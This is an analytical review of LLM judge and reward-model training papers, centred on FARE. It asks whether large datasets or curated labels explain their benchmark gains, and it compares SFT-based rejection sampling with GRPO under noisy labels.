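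Part of FARE-8B's gain makes up for general training that its base model had not received. The finished Qwen3-8B, which the developers chose not to start from, already scored 56.7 on ProcessBench. FARE-8B beats it by 6.8 points there but is slightly behind it on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. The gain on When2Call is also weaker evidence of improvement, because the training data includes preference pairs from the same project as the benchmark.

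FARE-8B's written critiques did not make it more accurate. When Xu and colleagues asked it for the verdict alone, its pairwise average rose from 66.0 to 69.2 and its ProcessBench score barely changed. This may be because a filter that checks only the verdict can let through many critiques that contributed nothing to that verdict. FARE-20B, however, did depend on its reasoning to find errors, and its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without it.

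A comparison with SCI-Verifier gives less support to large datasets. Its 8B verifier also started from Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on about 14,000 filtered examples, and scored 90.3 on VerifyBench-Hard, 12 points above FARE-8B. GPT-5 scored almost the same in both papers (90.4 and 90.5), so the two tests seem comparable. However, SCI-Verifier trained on only one task, while FARE trained on five. Prompts and reasoning length also matter, since the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored 84.4 in the SCI-Verifier paper and 70.9 in the FARE paper.

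### J1 and RM-R1 started from weaker models

FARE-8B beats J1-8B by 13.7 points on JudgeBench, and FARE-20B beats the 70B version of J1 by 4.3. Xu and colleagues present such results as evidence for scaling up data instead of developing new training methods. The starting scores suggest a different explanation:

| Judge | Judging examples | JudgeBench, before | JudgeBench, after | RM-Bench, before | RM-Bench, after |
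|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | 22,000 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| FARE-8B | 2.5 million | 48.3 | 55.7 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| J1-70B | 22,000 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| FARE-20B | 2.5 million | 59.4 | 64.3 | 89.9 | 90.5 |

FARE's lead over J1 on JudgeBench shrank during this training, from 16.0 to 13.7 points at 8B and from 10.8 to 4.3 points between the larger models. J1 improved more with less than a hundredth of the data. This doesn't prove that J1's training was better, since high scores are harder to improve, but FARE's higher final scores aren't evidence that its larger dataset was better either.

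RM-R1's reasoning models scored 46.9 on JudgeBench at 14B and 54.3 at 32B, both below FARE-8B. They started from DeepSeek-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, an older generation than Qwen3 or gpt-oss. Xu's team seems to have listed the wrong RM-Bench scores for RM-R1. Their figures, 79.6 and 81.5, are the averages over three benchmarks in the RM-R1 paper, which gives RM-Bench scores of 81.5 and 83.9. With those scores, the 14B model leads FARE-8B by 2.3 points instead of 0.4, and FARE-20B still leads the 32B model comfortably.

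### FARE in use

Xu and colleagues also used FARE as the verifier in GRPO, where it compared each answer with a reference. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 120 steps on questions from several subjects. With FARE-20B as the verifier, the trained model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2.

Much of that 10.9-point gain would have come from RL with almost any reasonable checker. The paper reports a 14.1 percent improvement over RL with string matching, which implies that string matching led to an average of about 39.6, or about 5.6 points less than FARE-20B. The same arithmetic gives about 41.3 for General-Verifier, a small model that other researchers had trained on data from this question set, and about 43.1 for FARE-8B. The benchmarks have fixed answers, as in RLLM's math tests, so reward hacking can't explain the gain.

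The experiment lacks a run with the original gpt-oss-20B as the verifier. That model was only 1.5 points behind FARE-20B on VerifyBench-Hard, and in Meta's RLLM experiments an untrained reasoning model produced most of the benefit. FARE's training may therefore have added little to the policy's result.

Another test does include the starting model, gpt-oss-20B, and training made a large difference there. The judge picks the best of ten solutions to a math problem written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A single solution from that model was right 24.7 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 53.5 percent. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-20B reached 29.8 percent and FARE-20B reached 49.9 percent. The gap was smaller on most other combinations of benchmark and solver, and it was at most one percentage point on easy grade-school problems.

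In a small follow-up, Xu's team fine-tuned FARE-20B on 15,000 pairs of programs well matched to one task, judging the quality of software tests. FARE's main training on 2.5 million examples had raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy on this task by 11.7 points, and the 15,000 pairs added another 10.5. The team did not report fine-tuning gpt-oss-20B on the pairs alone, so the paper doesn't show whether the 2.5 million examples were necessary.

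### Did the size of the dataset matter?

No experiment in the paper varies only the amount of data. The closest evidence is a plot of how often the judge picks the same answer when the two answers swap places. For FARE-8B, this consistency rose from 72.6 percent at the start of training to 82.3 percent at the end, and it also rose in an earlier run that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness to order "emerges" with data scale.

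The plot shows a single run over time, so the number of examples, updates and sampling rounds all grew together. Training repeatedly on the same 100,000 examples for as many rounds might have produced the same curve. Consistency is also only part of accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent even when the longer answer is worse.

The ablation run with FARE-8B's final settings scored about 5 points lower than the finished judge on both the pairwise average and ProcessBench. If that run used less data, the gap could reflect dataset size, but the paper does not explain the difference.

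#### Three times as much data for a code verifier

Tao and colleagues did vary the amount of data. Their coding agent tries to fix each issue 16 times, and a verifier picks the attempt most likely to have worked. The verifier reads the whole attempt, including the agent's commands and the final change to the code. It answers "yes" or "no" without written reasoning, and the probability of "yes" is the attempt's score.

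They trained one 8B verifier on 18,000 attempts, of which 5,000 had succeeded, and another on 6,000 attempts. With a single attempt per issue, the agent resolved 42.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Using a verifier to choose among several attempts raised this to 47.6 percent with the smaller training set and 49.6 percent with the larger one, gains of 5.4 and 7.4 points. The larger set's advantage grew with the number of attempts to choose from.

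The benchmark has 500 issues, so the final difference is 10 issues. This is modest evidence for scale, and it comes from data whose labels do not get worse as the dataset grows, because running the project's tests shows whether an attempt succeeded. The source of the data also mattered. With 6,000 examples, the verifier slightly beat a 14B verifier from another project with a similar amount of data (47.0 percent). Tao's team attributes this partly to training on attempts that resemble their own agent's.

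#### Curated and uncurated preferences

The clearest comparison of size and quality comes from conventional reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train models of up to 8 billion parameters. These models use the Bradley-Terry loss and output a single number with no written reasoning, so the results show how data affects a model's ability to judge preferences, but not its ability to learn to explain a judgment.

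Annotators first check pairs under a strict protocol. They may use search engines and language models but are responsible for the final decision. Language models then label more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. A reward model trains on the result, and its mistakes determine which pairs to label next. After eight rounds, two reward models help sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

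Liu and colleagues tested four versions of the first-stage data, using an early form of the dataset. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with their original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Only pairs whose labels passed the checks | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus failed pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |
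| Filtering by models alone, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |

Dropping the doubtful pairs raised the final score by 6.8 points, although it left less data. Putting some of them back with reversed labels added another 4 points, so more data helped once the labels were better. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the small seed dataset. A model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of that mixture, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

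Pooling datasets without checking them did not help either. The team trained one model on all the popular open preference datasets combined and a separate model on each dataset. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single-dataset model.

Human guidance was expensive, with fewer than 20 annotators working for about nine months at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The protocol they followed mattered more than the use of human annotators. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 under the full protocol.

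The finished data also produced strong models. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while J1-8B, which started from the same model, scored 73.4. The two models differ in design as well as data, and nobody has trained a generative judge on the Skywork pairs. Training on the dataset also doesn't guarantee such a high score, since the version built on Qwen3-8B reached only 82.6.

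The curated data also helped in RL training. Liu's team started with a Llama-3.1-8B policy that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. RL with their new 8B reward model raised the average to 40.9, while RL with their previous reward model lowered it to 31.6.

### Large datasets still involve selection

These results do not support adding data indiscriminately. The Skywork team rejected 14 million of its 40 million pairs, then found that an 8B model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when it also trained on rejected pairs with reversed labels. Tao and colleagues, who trained the coding agent itself, gained 0.6 points by removing about 500 low-quality successes from the training data and another 1.2 by adding 4,000 failed attempts that had at least found the right file.

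FARE's 2.5 million examples were also selected before training, through the choice of sources and the use of questions with checkable answers. The loop then filters them again, more strictly for some tasks than for others. With two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses gets at least one of four attempts right 94 percent of the time, so few examples are dropped. A solution with nine steps has ten possible verdicts, because the error can be in any step or in none. A guessing judge would then get all four attempts wrong 66 percent of the time, and those examples would be dropped.

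### Why supervised training might cope better with uneven data

FARE improved when trained on a large data mixture, while SCI-Verifier found that RL gained little from 180,000 mixed examples. One possible reason is that SFT on accepted outputs uses easy examples, which GRPO ignores. This is a hypothesis, because none of these projects compared the two methods on judging data with a known share of wrong labels.

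Take the earlier invented dataset of 70 easy items, 20 useful ones and 10 with wrong labels. The table shows what each method would learn from if the judge wrote four judgments per item:

| Items | Number | Chance of matching the label | Examples kept for SFT | Mixed groups for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 0.99 | 70.0 | 2.8 |
| Useful | 20 | 0.6 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Mislabeled | 10 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
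| Mislabeled share | | | 3.7% | 14.9% |

Both methods learn from about three mislabeled items, but in SFT these are mixed with 90 correctly labeled ones. GRPO also trains on the rejected judgments. If one of four judgments matches a wrong label, GRPO gives that judgment an advantage of 1.73 and penalizes the three sound ones. SFT trains on the bad judgment once and does not use the other three.

This protection is weaker than the number of examples suggests, because an easy example changes the judge very little when it would have written the same verdict anyway. A right verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a wrong one to which it assigns 0.1 adds 2.30. Easy examples may still help by reinforcing sound reasoning in the rest of the trace.

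FARE's easy-to-hard ordering could also hurt training. In the invented dataset, the model matches the label exactly once in four attempts on about six items, and nearly half of those items are mislabeled. The ordering puts them together at the end of each round, with no correctly labeled easy examples after them until the next batch. Shuffling the hardest examples among the others would avoid this, but might reduce step-level accuracy.

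Uneven difficulty can also skew rejection sampling. When Aletheia trained its RAFT verifier without a cap on correct judgments per list, easy lists dominated the training. FARE avoids this problem by keeping one judgment per example.

Existing studies come close to testing the hypothesis but do not test it directly. Xiong and colleagues found that questions whose sampled answers were all wrong did the most harm in a simple form of RL, but GRPO and rejection sampling already get no training signal from those questions. Zhu and Kang found that GRPO and its newer variants began to collapse on AIME after 400 steps when half the labels were wrong, but they did not run SFT on accepted outputs for comparison. A direct test would start FARE's loop and GRPO from the same judge, reverse a known share of the labels, and give both methods the same computing budget.
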